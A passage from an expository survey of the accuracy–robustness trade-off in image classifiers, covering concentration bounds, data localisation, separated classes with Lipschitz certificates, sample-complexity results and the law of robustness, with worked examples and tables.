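Real images are not spread through the cube in this way. At ε = 1, the bound guarantees nothing once U exceeds about 3,400. If 12 pixels never exceed half brightness in a class, that class occupies at most 1/2¹² of the cube, so U is at least 4,096. Handwritten digits on a black background easily meet this condition. In the ℓ∞ norm at ε = 8/255, the formula guarantees nothing even for U = 1, though Shafahi and colleagues give a sharper version that can help when there are many classes.

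Shafahi and colleagues also showed that adding pixels does not by itself make classifiers more fragile. If every MNIST pixel becomes a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels, the dimension quadruples, but the ℓ2 change needed to fool the best classifier doubles, as does the ℓ2 norm of the image. Enlarged MNIST images have 3,136 values and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072, yet CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more fragile, even after adversarial training. They attribute at least part of the difference to weaker correlation between neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10, which spreads its images over more of the cube. They suspect the limits for complex images are worse than intuition suggests, but say nobody can know them exactly.

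Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replaced the density assumption with one about how images arise. A generator is a function, usually a neural network, that turns a list of d random Gaussian numbers into an image. They assume that it is smooth, so that changing the numbers by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt. If no label covers more than half of the images, then for any classifier the share of images that a change of size η can move to another label is at least

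1 − √(π/2) × exp(−η²/(2L²)).

At η = 2L this is 83%. If L = 1 and the typical image has length √d, a change of this size is 20% of the image's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. The relevant dimension, d, is the number of random inputs, not the number of pixels.

Smoothness is a strong assumption. If the generator is continuous, its images form one connected set, in which any image can change gradually into any other. If every image in this set has a true label, the classes must touch somewhere, so the assumption excludes separated classes. Fawzi and colleagues note that using a different generator for each class breaks the smoothness. They also infer from the theorem that if human vision is robust to small changes, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with very many random inputs.

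For images from a generator trained on CIFAR-10, their bound implies that a change of 10% of an image's length is enough to alter the label of a quarter of the images, whatever the classifier. For an adversarially trained network, a change of 0.2%, 50 times smaller, was enough to alter the same share of labels. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, derived bounds for generators that take the class as an input, and again found a large gap between the robustness the bounds allow and that of the best trained models.

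### Data that occupy almost no volume

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) reply in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that the bounds do not hold for data concentrated in a tiny part of the space, and that a robust classifier usually needs such data anyway. A classifier can be robust at an input only if the input lies more than ε inside the region with its label. In high dimensions, almost none of a region's volume is that far inside. For example, removing a layer 0.1 thick from a ball of radius 1 in 784 dimensions leaves about 10⁻³⁶ of its volume, and no other shape of the same volume would keep more.

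So if some classifier has robust error δ, at least one class must have a share 1 − δ of its probability inside a volume of at most C × exp(−nε), where C is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class. Pal and colleagues call such data concentrated. Later papers use the term "localised", which avoids confusion with concentration of measure.

Localisation alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes may occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated, though they allow some exceptions. At most a share γ of each class's probability may lie within 2ε of the regions where the other classes are localised. When both conditions hold, there is a classifier with robust error of at most δ + γ.

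Their example on the sphere shows that high dimension can even help the defender. One class lies within distance 0.1 of a point P, and its density grows without limit toward P, which makes the bound of Shafahi and colleagues vacuous. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. In 500 dimensions, concentration of measure places almost all of this second class near the equator relative to P, about 1.57 away along the surface. A boundary at distance 0.6 from P therefore withstands steps of 0.5 from every point of the first class and from all but a negligible share of the second.

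Existence alone gives no method for finding the classifier or certifying it. Pal and colleagues provide both for data near a union of subspaces, which means that each class lies near its own flat, low-dimensional sheet through the origin. Computer vision researchers have long used this model, for example to group photographs of faces taken under varying light. The classifier works as follows:

1. It approximates the input by a weighted sum of training images, with a penalty on the total size of the weights so that it uses only a few images.
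2. It predicts a label from those of the images it used, for instance by majority vote.

The certificate comes from an equivalent geometric problem. Each training image s requires its inner product with a vector v to lie between −1 and 1. The vectors that meet all these requirements form a many-sided solid. The classifier multiplies the input by a constant and finds the point of the solid nearest to the result. If this point is on a face, the training images that define the face determine the label. All inputs whose nearest point is on the same face get the same label, and they fill a polyhedron that extends outward from the face. The certificate may therefore cover some very large changes to the input but miss some small ones.

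Pal and colleagues compared this classifier with randomised smoothing on MNIST images scaled to length 1. They attacked the smoothed network using only changes inside the new classifier's certified polyhedra, where the new classifier's answers cannot change by construction. The smoothed network's accuracy fell below 10%, the level of guessing, at an ℓ2 radius of about 0.4. The test favours the new method, since an unrestricted adversary can leave the polyhedron. Pal and colleagues also found changes that smoothing's certificate covers and theirs does not. Their theory requires clean training images to lie exactly on the subspaces, which may not be true of real datasets.

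Follow-up work extends the idea. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) proves that localisation is also necessary for robustness against an adversary who changes only a few pixels, and that a separated form of localisation is sufficient however the size of the perturbation is measured. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) looks for suitable structure in the internal representations of pretrained networks rather than in pixels.

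### Measuring the limit on real images

Zhao calls the sphere bound a warning about geometry, not a proof about real images. Gilmer and colleagues made a first attempt to test whether it applies to real images. All directions on a sphere are alike, but MNIST images vary greatly along a few directions and little along the others. A half-space placed across the most variable direction contained 1% of the images, and its average ℓ2 distance from an image was 6.59. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance from an image to the nearest error was only 1.3. The geometry of the images would therefore have allowed the network's errors to be much further away.

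Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this into a general method. They search for a region that holds at least a chosen share of the images, such as 5%, but adds as few images as possible when widened by ε. A classifier that erred exactly in that region would have 5% standard error, and its error under attack would be the share of images in the widened region. A better search can only lower the error under attack, so, apart from sampling error, the method overstates the fragility that concentration forces.

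Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, improved the search by using half-spaces instead of combinations of boxes. On artificial Gaussian data where the correct answer was about 26%, the older method gave 90% and theirs 26.4%. These are the estimates for real images in the ℓ∞ norm:

| Dataset and radius | Minimum standard error | Error under attack, 2019 estimate | Error under attack, 2021 estimate |
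|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5% | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5% | 28.8% | 7.3% |

Mahloujifar and colleagues compared their estimates of the lowest possible error under attack with the errors of networks that Madry and colleagues had trained adversarially. At matching standard error, the estimate for MNIST was 8.3% and the network's error under attack was 10.7%, so the network seemed close to the limit. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the figures were 29.2% and 53.0%. The better search then removed most of the apparent limit on both datasets. At 8/255, widening the best region it found adds only about one percentage point of error, whereas the attack added 40 points to the CIFAR-10 network's standard error of 12.7%. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of fragility on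 these benchmarks.

But the best region may be one that no real classifier would misclassify. A half-space across the most variable direction can consist of easy images far from any class boundary, while trained networks tend to fail on ambiguous ones. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, therefore restricted the search to regions whose images people found about as hard to label as those that the best networks misclassified. They measured this difficulty by how much people disagreed, using a dataset with many people's labels for each CIFAR-10 test image.

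For classifiers with at least 8% standard error, this lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy at 8/255 from 90% to 82%. The best trained model at the time had about 92% standard accuracy and 66% empirical robust accuracy. Even with the lower limit, geometry and ambiguous images explain at most about 10 points of that 26-point gap, leaving about 16 unexplained.

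## The argument that separated classes allow all three

The argument from fragile features applies only when classes overlap, and the geometric bounds that hold even for perfect classifiers apply only when data is spread widely through the input space. If a minimum distance separates the classes, one function can label every input correctly and keep the same label under any small change to the input, and a single evaluation of the function can certify this robustness.

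In a simple example, class A is a single point, the origin, and class B is the sphere of radius 2r around it. Let

f(x) = ‖x‖ − r,

where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of x, and let the classifier answer A if f(x) is negative and B otherwise. Since f is −r at the origin and +r everywhere on the sphere, the classifier makes no mistakes. Moving an input by a distance t changes its length by at most t, so the Lipschitz constant of f is 1, and no change shorter than r can alter the sign of f at an input from either class. The size of f(x) is therefore a certificate. For a 784-pixel image, computing it takes 784 squarings, a sum, a square root and a subtraction.

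### Scoring each class by its distance

Yang and colleagues proved that a similar construction works for any number of classes of any shape. Suppose that any two possible inputs with different labels are at least 2r apart, in whichever norm limits the adversary. Give each class i the score

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest possible input of class i) / r,

and predict the class with the lowest score.

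An input from class y is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other class, so its score is 0 for y and at least 2 for the rest. By the triangle inequality, moving the input by t changes each distance by at most t. After a move of length r, the score for y is at most 1 and every other score is at least 1, so the correct class still has the lowest score or ties for it. In the example, the scores for A and B are equal where ‖x‖ = r, which is the same boundary that f gives.

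The tie makes the theorem slightly too strong as Yang and colleagues state it, because they include changes of length exactly r. If two inputs from different classes are exactly 2r apart, their midpoint is at distance r from both, so any label the classifier gives it is wrong for one of them. In the example, every B input has such a midpoint between itself and the origin. A classifier that labels any of these midpoints B fails at the origin, and one that labels them all A fails at every B input. So if the classes are equally common, no classifier has robust accuracy above 50% at ε = r, although f has 100% at every smaller radius. The theorem holds if the gap must be more than 2r, or if only changes shorter than r count.

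These scores also give a certificate. The difference between two of them is at least 2 on the data and changes by at most 2/r per unit of distance, so it cannot reach zero within a distance less than r. Away from the data, the certified radius can be much smaller than the distance to the boundary. For example, at a point 4r from the origin, the scores are 4 for A and 2 for B, which certifies a radius of r, but the boundary is 3r away.

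### Choosing the function behind the boundary

Many functions produce the same labels, but a certifier may work well on only some of them. Let g equal f inside the boundary and 10f outside it. Since f and g have the same sign everywhere, they define the same classifier, with the same robust inputs. But g has Lipschitz constant 10, so dividing the margin by that constant certifies the origin only up to radius r/10.

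Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, pointed out that dividing a network's output by its Lipschitz constant gives a function that has constant 1 and assigns the same labels. Limiting the Lipschitz constant therefore does not by itself restrict which classifiers are available. To demonstrate this, they trained a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with randomly assigned labels. It reached 99.96% accuracy on those labels. However, dividing the output by a constant also shrinks the margins, so the limit does not make the certificates large.

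For two classes, the function with the largest certificates for a given boundary is the signed distance, which is the distance from x to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Béthune and colleagues proved that its certificate at x equals the exact distance at which the label can change. The best attack is also trivial to compute, because one step of length |f(x)| along the gradient, in the direction that moves f toward zero, lands on the boundary. In the example, f itself is the signed distance.

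Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, extended the idea to any number of classes and used it to define a weaker kind of completeness. For a classifier F, let R(F, ε) be the set of inputs at which no change shorter than ε alters the label. For a function f, let C(f, ε) be the set of inputs that the certifier approves. A certifier is complete on a family of functions if, for every classifier F that the family can produce, the family contains a function f′ such that

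f′ gives the same labels as F everywhere, and C(f′, ε) = R(F, ε).

Ordinary completeness would require C(f, ε) = R(F, ε) for every function f in the family. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no fast certifier can achieve this for those networks unless P = NP. Leino's definition requires only one suitable function for each boundary, and the learner has to supply it.

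This moves the difficulty from certifying a network to converting it into a signed distance. If a fast method could convert any ReLU network into a signed distance that was also fast to evaluate, it would give a fast way to decide whether the network was robust at a given input, which is an NP-complete problem. Leino's result therefore helps someone who trains a network with certification in mind, but it gives no general way to certify a network that has already been trained.

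The theorem itself concerns functions with a finite Lipschitz constant. This is a broad family: as Brau and colleagues explain, it includes every feed-forward network built from standard layers, except those with attention layers, the central component of transformers. Leino proved that comparing the margin with the Lipschitz constant is complete on this family. Given a classifier F from the family, let d(x) be the distance from x to its decision boundary. The new function gives the predicted class the score d(x) and every other class the score 0. The labels stay the same, and the margin at x is d(x). It remains to show that, between any two inputs x and x′, the difference between two classes' scores changes by at most ‖x − x′‖:

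- If x and x′ have the same label, the difference changes by at most |d(x) − d(x′)|. Let a be the boundary point nearest to x′. Then d(x) ≤ ‖x − a‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + d(x′), and the same argument works with x and x′ exchanged.
- If they have different labels, the straight line between them crosses the boundary at some point a. The difference changes by at most d(x) + d(x′), which is no more than ‖x − a‖ + ‖a − x′‖ = ‖x − x′‖.

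The relevant Lipschitz constant is therefore 1, and the certifier approves x exactly when d(x) ≥ ε, which means that no change shorter than ε reaches the boundary. The certifier therefore misses no robust input. Leino also avoids the problem with ties by counting only changes shorter than ε. The proof uses nothing about the norm beyond the triangle inequality and straight lines, so it also works for the ℓ∞ norm. There the example becomes a point inside the surface of a cube, and f(x) is the largest absolute coordinate of x, minus r.

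### Joining the two results

Mangal and colleagues, who include Leino, combine these results. If the classes are separated, the distance-based classifier has a boundary at least r from every possible input. Leino's function for that boundary then certifies every possible input at radius r. The classifier has 100% standard, robust and certified accuracy, and each certificate requires one evaluation. Mangal and colleagues conclude that accuracy, robustness and efficient certifiability do not conflict in theory.

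This is also their answer to the worry that training a network to suit an incomplete certifier must harm the network. A certifier can be loose on most functions without doing harm, as long as the learner can reach a function on which it is tight.

The argument assumes that the classes are separated. Mangal and colleagues defend this assumption with the point they also make against the Tsipras distribution, that robustness presupposes a stable correct answer. In their view, an adversarial example should cause a mistake, and switching between two equally valid labels is not a mistake. Any definition of robustness has to assume that some changes to an input preserve the correct answer, though people may disagree about which ones.

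The same assumption appears in their theorem on what certified accuracy guarantees. Let T(x) be the true label of x, defined for altered inputs as well as ordinary ones, and assume that it stays constant within ε of every possible input. The adversary sees x and adds a change δ of length at most ε, possibly chosen at random. A user cares about the true label of the altered input, so the accuracy under attack is the probability that F(x + δ) = T(x + δ). Then

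P[F(x + δ) = T(x + δ)]

= P[F(x + δ) = T(x)]

≥ P[F(x′) = T(x) for every x′ within ε of x]

≥ P[F(x) = T(x) and the certifier approves x].

The first step relies on the true label being stable, the second replaces the adversary's change with the worst possible change, and the third relies on the certifier being sound. The last line is the certified accuracy, so no adversary within the radius can push accuracy below it.

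Without a stable true label, the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose 90% of the inputs in the example belong to class B, and the classifier always predicts B. Its certified accuracy is 90% at any radius. But an adversary with ε = 2r can move every B input to the origin, where the true label is A, which makes the classifier wrong on every input.

Certified accuracy on a test set is an estimate of the true certified accuracy, which is the quantity in the theorem. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, limits the difference between the two. With 10,000 independently drawn test images, the true certified accuracy is at most 1.2 percentage points below the measured one, with 95% confidence.

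The input a deployed system receives may already be altered. Mangal and colleagues prove that if the certifier approves the received input at radius ε, the original must have the same predicted label, since it lies within ε of the received input. But an attack can move the input too close to the boundary to be certified. With ε = 0.9r, an adversary can move a B input to a distance of 1.1r from the origin, where f is 0.1r. The answer is still correct, but a system that requires a certificate of 0.9r will withhold it. Mangal and colleagues note that an adversary can exploit this to make a system less useful. To certify every attacked input as well, the boundary must be at least 2ε from each original, which requires classes at least 4ε apart, whereas 2ε is enough for correct answers under attack.

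### What an existence proof leaves open

Both constructions require information that a learner doesn't have. The distance-based classifier needs each class's support, the full set of its possible inputs, which nobody has for a class such as photographs of cats. Béthune and colleagues say that no one can construct the best signed distance explicitly, because it depends on the classifier with the best standard accuracy, which is unknown. Mangal and colleagues say that the ideal function exists but may not be easy, or even practical, to learn.

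Replacing each support with the training examples gives the nearest-neighbour rule, which Yang and colleagues distinguish from their classifier. The two agree only if the supports are known or the sample is infinite. On a finite sample, the rule fails in the example as it does on the two concentric spheres. In 784 dimensions, a random B input is about 2.83r from other B inputs but only 2r from the origin, so the rule almost always labels it A. The rule labels a B input correctly only if a B training example lies within 60 degrees of it, as seen from the origin. The probability that a random B example does so is about 3 × 10⁻⁵¹, so the rule would need more than 10⁵⁰ training examples to get even half of the B inputs right.

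A learner built to compare lengths would need one example of each class. It would set the threshold halfway between their lengths, 0 and 2r, which gives f. The separation is the same in both cases, so we can infer little from separation alone about how many examples a learner needs.

"Efficient" also has a narrow meaning in the three-way claim. The certificate takes one evaluation of the function, but the theorem does not limit how long that evaluation takes or how large a network must be to compute the function. The distance to a sphere is easy to compute, but finding the distance to an arbitrary network's boundary can be as hard as certifying the network.

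A close approximation to the signed distance is enough, however. Brau and colleagues describe a theorem by Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb that suitably designed networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can approximate any function with the same Lipschitz bound as closely as desired on a bounded region. If such a network stays within r/100 of the signed distance, its output at every possible input has the correct sign and an absolute value of at least 0.99r, so it certifies 99% of the original radius. This argument covers two classes, for which one output is enough, but Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent theorem for networks with several outputs. Leino also shows that networks made of linear pieces can need many extra units to approximate a curved distance function.

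The claim also depends on measuring robustness at one fixed radius. Béthune and colleagues studied the average certified radius instead, counting the radius as negative wherever the classifier is wrong. By this measure, accuracy and robustness can conflict even when the classes are separated. Consider two equally common classes on a line. The negative class has 60% of its inputs at 0 and 40% at 2, and the positive class has 40% at 1 and 60% at 3. A classifier that changes its answer halfway between neighbouring points is always right and certifies every input at a radius of 0.5. The function x − 0.5 is wrong about the inputs at 2, so its accuracy is 80%, but its average radius is 0.7 because its large radius at 3 makes up for those errors. No perfectly accurate function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 averages more than 0.6. Béthune and colleagues prove that in extreme cases the function with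 the highest average can be wrong almost half the time, even though the classes don't overlap.

### What happens when the classes are closer

A lack of ε-separation need not cause a conflict of optima, as in the example of the equally common Gaussian classes, although Mangal and colleagues remark that it always brings a trade-off. Their remark is right about a ceiling effect, given their definition's assumption that each input has a single true label. If two possible inputs with different labels are less than 2ε apart, no classifier can be robustly correct at both, because their midpoint is within ε of each. The same applies to all inputs close enough to those two, so every classifier fails to be robustly correct on a positive share of the data. Perfect robust accuracy is therefore impossible, even though perfect standard accuracy remains possible.

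A conflict of optima requires the classes to be closer still, with inputs of different classes within ε of each other. If no two such inputs exist, we can take the classifier with the best robust accuracy and change its answer to the true label at every possible input, leaving it unchanged everywhere else. Its standard accuracy is then 100%. Its robust accuracy has not fallen, because any possible input within ε of a robustly correct one has the same true label, so the original classifier already labeled it correctly. The corrected classifier is therefore best on both measures.

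The example passes through all three situations as the adversary gets stronger. Again let class B have 90% of the inputs.

| Perturbation radius | Best standard accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Can one classifier achieve both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε < r | 100% | 100% | Yes, with the boundary at distance r from the origin |
| r ≤ ε < 2r | 100% | 90% | Yes, with the boundary closer to the origin than 2r − ε |
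| ε ≥ 2r | 100% | 90% | No |

In the middle row, the classifier gives up robustness at the origin to protect every B input, but it still labels the origin correctly when there is no attack. In the last row, the adversary can move each class onto the other, so any classifier with perfect standard accuracy has a robust accuracy of zero. Always answering B gives the highest robust accuracy there.

Even the ceiling effect may disappear when the same input can occur with different labels. An example is the Tsipras distribution without its weak features, where the input is −1 or +1 and matches the label 95% of the time. The classes are not separated at any radius. Yet for every ε below 1, predicting the label from the sign of the input gives 95% standard accuracy, which is the best possible, and 95% robust accuracy, because the adversary cannot change the sign.

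Yang and colleagues connect their theorem to adversarial pruning, a method that removes training examples until the remaining classes are separated. The same idea applies to a whole distribution. Apart from ties, the maximum robust accuracy is the largest share of inputs that one can keep while the classes stay separated, because the inputs on which a classifier is robustly correct are always separated, and the distance-based classifier is robustly correct on any separated set. For the two equally common Gaussian classes described at the start, keeping the largest share means discarding the 6.7% of inputs that are on the wrong side of the boundary or within ε of it, which leaves the 93.3% calculated earlier.

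Those Gaussian classes have a ceiling effect but no conflict. Small changes to the set-up bring the conflict back. Dobriban and colleagues place a third class, with 30% of the inputs, midway between two others with 35% each. The classifier with the best standard accuracy predicts the middle class for inputs near the centre, but a classifier that never predicts that class can have better robust accuracy.

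Changing the norm can also make accuracy and robustness conflict. In *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) considered two equally common Gaussian classes and an ℓ∞ adversary. If the features are independent, the most accurate classifier is also the most robust only if all the features that distinguish the classes have means of the same size, and that size is at least ε. They call such symmetry "unimaginable" in practice, so a conflict is normal for overlapping classes like these.

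The loss in standard accuracy can still be very small. The best robust classifier subtracts ε from the size of each mean, stopping at zero, before weighting the features. Suppose two features have variance 1 and means of 0.5 and 1.5. The best standard accuracy is 94.3%, and the best robust classifier's is 0.14 percentage points lower at ε = 0.25 and 0.03 points lower at ε = 0.125. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove that for small ε the loss is at most of order ε², because a small ε tilts the boundary only slightly and standard accuracy is nearly flat around its maximum. The loss also vanishes exponentially fast as the best standard accuracy approaches 100%. They add that practical training methods rarely come close to this.

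## The argument that the cost comes from data, network size and computation

If the classes are separated, a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, but a learner has to find it with a finite sample, a network of limited size and limited computation. More resources or better methods could in principle recover any accuracy lost to these limits, though some theorems show that the resources required are far beyond what is feasible.

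### Robustness can take more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two equally common Gaussian classes in d dimensions, with means θ and −θ. They chose the noise level so that one training example is enough for 99% standard accuracy, and asked how many a learner needs for accuracy that is robust to ℓ∞-bounded perturbations.

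Suppose d = 10,000, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation 6. A simple learner flips the signs of the negative examples, averages all the examples, and uses the average as a linear classifier's weights. After one example, each weight is the correct value plus noise about six times as large. On an ordinary input, most of this noise cancels, and the score has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 3,650, so its sign is almost always right. But an adversary can lower the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The noise increases that sum to about 48,500, so at ε = 0.5 the adversary can lower the score by about 24,300.

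| Training examples | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | below 0.1% |
| 5 | above 99.9% | about 20% |
| 15 | above 99.9% | about 99% |

Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for ε up to 1/4, this learner needs at most a constant times ε²√d examples for 99% robust accuracy, or one example if that product is less than one. They also proved that no learner can improve on this bound by more than a factor of order log d.

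In the proof of the lower bound, the adversary removes the information the learner has gained from the training data. After a few noisy examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is close to zero in every coordinate. If every coordinate of the estimate is smaller than ε, the adversary can subtract the whole estimate from each positive input and add it to each negative one. Given only the training data, both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero. Suppose d is 100 million, the noise is 60, and the coordinates of θ are drawn from a standard normal distribution. One example still gives 99.7% standard accuracy, but by the formula of Schmidt and colleagues, no learner with 20 examples can average more than 50.1% robust accuracy at ε = 0.5, although a learner who knew θ would have almost perfect robust accuracy.

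How much extra data robustness requires depends heavily on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also considered inputs whose coordinates are all exactly +1 or −1, like the nearly black-and-white pixels of MNIST. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes any ℓ∞ change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough for both standard and robust accuracy. A linear classifier cannot round, so it still needs many more examples to be robust. Adding a rounding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of MNIST images needed for robustness but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

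On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified nearly all the attacked training images correctly, but only 47% of the attacked test images. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, standard accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. A shortage of examples would produce both results. In the Gaussian model, this shortage disappears as the sample grows and does not affect standard accuracy, so it can explain why robust accuracy is low but not why robust training makes a network worse on ordinary images.

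The Gaussian classes overlap slightly, but *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) shows that the gap can persist even when a linear classifier with perfect standard and robust accuracy exists. For any learner and any sample size n, some distribution of this kind gives an expected robust error of at least order d/n. On the same distribution, the standard method of choosing the boundary with the widest margin has an expected standard error of order 1/n.

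In these hard distributions, the two classes are only just far enough apart for a boundary to stay the adversary's radius, ε, away from every possible input. Many boundaries separate the classes, but only one keeps this distance, and the learner can find it only by seeing inputs at the edges of the classes. The number of such inputs it needs grows with the dimension.

If the classes are further apart than that, the dependence on dimension goes away. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove this with a version of the perceptron, one of the oldest learning algorithms. It starts with a weight vector w of zero. For each example it finds the worst allowed change, and if the changed input is on the wrong side, it adds that input to w (or subtracts it, for the negative class). Suppose some boundary through the origin stays at least γ away from every changed input, and no changed input is longer than R.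 Then each correction increases the component of w perpendicular to that boundary by at least γ, and increases the squared length of w by at most R². After M corrections,

Mγ ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ R√M, so M ≤ (R/γ)².

With R = 10γ, the algorithm makes at most 100 corrections in total, however many dimensions the inputs have. The limit on corrections therefore depends on how far the separation exceeds the minimum that robustness requires.

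Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, proved a more general upper limit on the number of examples needed. Suppose the learner knows a list of F classifiers, one of which is robust. Each bad candidate is likely to fail when tested on a moderate number of examples, so the number needed to eliminate all the bad candidates grows only with the logarithm of F. For the Gaussian model, this gives a number of order d. If a neural network can generate each class's inputs, the number is roughly proportional to the number of weights in the network times the number of layers. But the learner has to test every candidate, which can take exponentially long.

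### How correct examples can raise the error

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) explains how robust training can make predictions on ordinary inputs worse. Its setting is linear regression, where the learner predicts a number instead of a class. Training on altered inputs can raise the error on ordinary inputs even though all the labels are correct, including those of the altered inputs, and the best predictor has no error with or without an adversary.

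In a numerical version of their three-dimensional example, the true rule is y = x₁ + x₃, so the correct weights are (1, 0, 1). The adversary may add c(1, 1, −1) to an input, for any c between −1 and 1. This never changes the true y, because the changes in x₁ and x₃ cancel. The learner has one training example, the input (0, 0, 1) with y = 1. Many weight vectors fit it. The learner picks the shortest, as many training methods do in effect, and gets (0, 0, 1).

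Adding the altered input (1, 1, 0), which also has y = 1, means the first two weights must add up to 1. The shortest solution splits this equally between them, giving (0.5, 0.5, 1). The adversary can no longer change the prediction, but the second weight should be 0 and is now off by 0.5. If x₂ varies much more than x₁ in the population, this error raises the mean squared error by more than the improvement in the first weight lowers it. With independent Gaussian coordinates, where x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ has variance 10, the mean squared errors are as follows.

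| Training method | Weights | Standard error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example only | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 3.60 |
| With the altered example | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| With unlabelled inputs as well | (0.91, 0.09, 1) | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The first two rows look like an ordinary trade-off between accuracy and robustness, although the data contain none. The harm comes from the preference for short weight vectors, which treats a mistake in either weight as equally serious. Raghunathan and colleagues give the general condition for this example: if the true weights are θ₁ and θ₂, with a positive sum, and the variances are λ₁ and λ₂, the altered example raises the standard error exactly when

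λ₂(θ₁ − 3θ₂) > λ₁(3θ₁ − θ₂).

With θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0, this means x₂ has more than three times the variance of x₁. If the variances are equal, the altered example halves the error instead. One more labelled example, such as (0, 1, 0) with y = 0, would determine all three weights correctly and end the trade-off.

The last row of the table uses robust self-training, a method that several groups had proposed shortly before. It has three steps:

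1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled data.
2. Use this model to label a large number of unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a robust model on both sets.

In the example, x₂ varies more than x₁ across the unlabelled inputs. Among the weights that fit the training example and resist the adversary, the method picks those whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. This puts most of the weight on x₁, where a change affects those predictions least. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that for linear regression without noise, and with unlimited unlabelled inputs, the method's standard error is never higher than the ordinary model's, and its error under attack equals its standard error.

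They tried the same method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled photographs and ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with unlabelled images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

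Without unlabelled images, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by 7.9 points. Adding them cut the loss to 4.6 points, measured against an ordinary network that used the same images, and raised robust accuracy by almost 13 points. If the data imposed a fixed conflict between standard and robust accuracy, the loss could not keep shrinking while robust accuracy rose, so at least part of the original loss came from a shortage of data. The remaining 4.6 points may have the same cause or a different one.

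Raghunathan and colleagues also found that more labelled data narrowed the gap in standard error between adversarial and ordinary training. Tsipras and colleagues had reported nearly the reverse, that adversarial training helped standard accuracy on small samples and hurt it on large ones. The two findings may apply to different ranges of sample size. Raghunathan and colleagues cite concurrent work by Min and colleagues, who proved that in a simple model the gap first widens with sample size and then closes if the adversary is weak, but never closes if the adversary is strong enough to change the true answer.

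### Smooth functions can take more parameters

A network may also be too small. To fit n labels, a model needs roughly n adjustable parameters, just as solving n equations takes n unknowns. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy labels with a smooth function can take about d times as many, where d is the dimension of the inputs. If a model has p parameters, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

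√(nd/p),

leaving out logarithms and a factor that depends on the noise and on how closely the model fits the labels. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The model's output depends smoothly on its parameters, and the parameters are not astronomically large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all of them, as on a high-dimensional sphere. A mixture of several such distributions also qualifies.
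- The labels contain noise that nobody could predict from the input, and the model fits the training labels more closely than this noise should permit.

The argument works by counting functions. Suppose the labels are random, +1 or −1. By isoperimetry, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L is almost constant on the inputs, so the chance that it fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). Up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, a model with p parameters can produce only about exp(p) noticeably different functions. So p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels. This bound is nearly the best possible, because a function that stores every training input with its label and puts a smooth bump around each has n(d + 1) parameters and a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with n or d.

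CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. If the images are scaled to a length of about 1 and the labels lie between −1 and 1, the law gives these orders of magnitude:

| Parameters | Smallest possible Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 |
| 10 million | 4 |
| 154 million | 1 |

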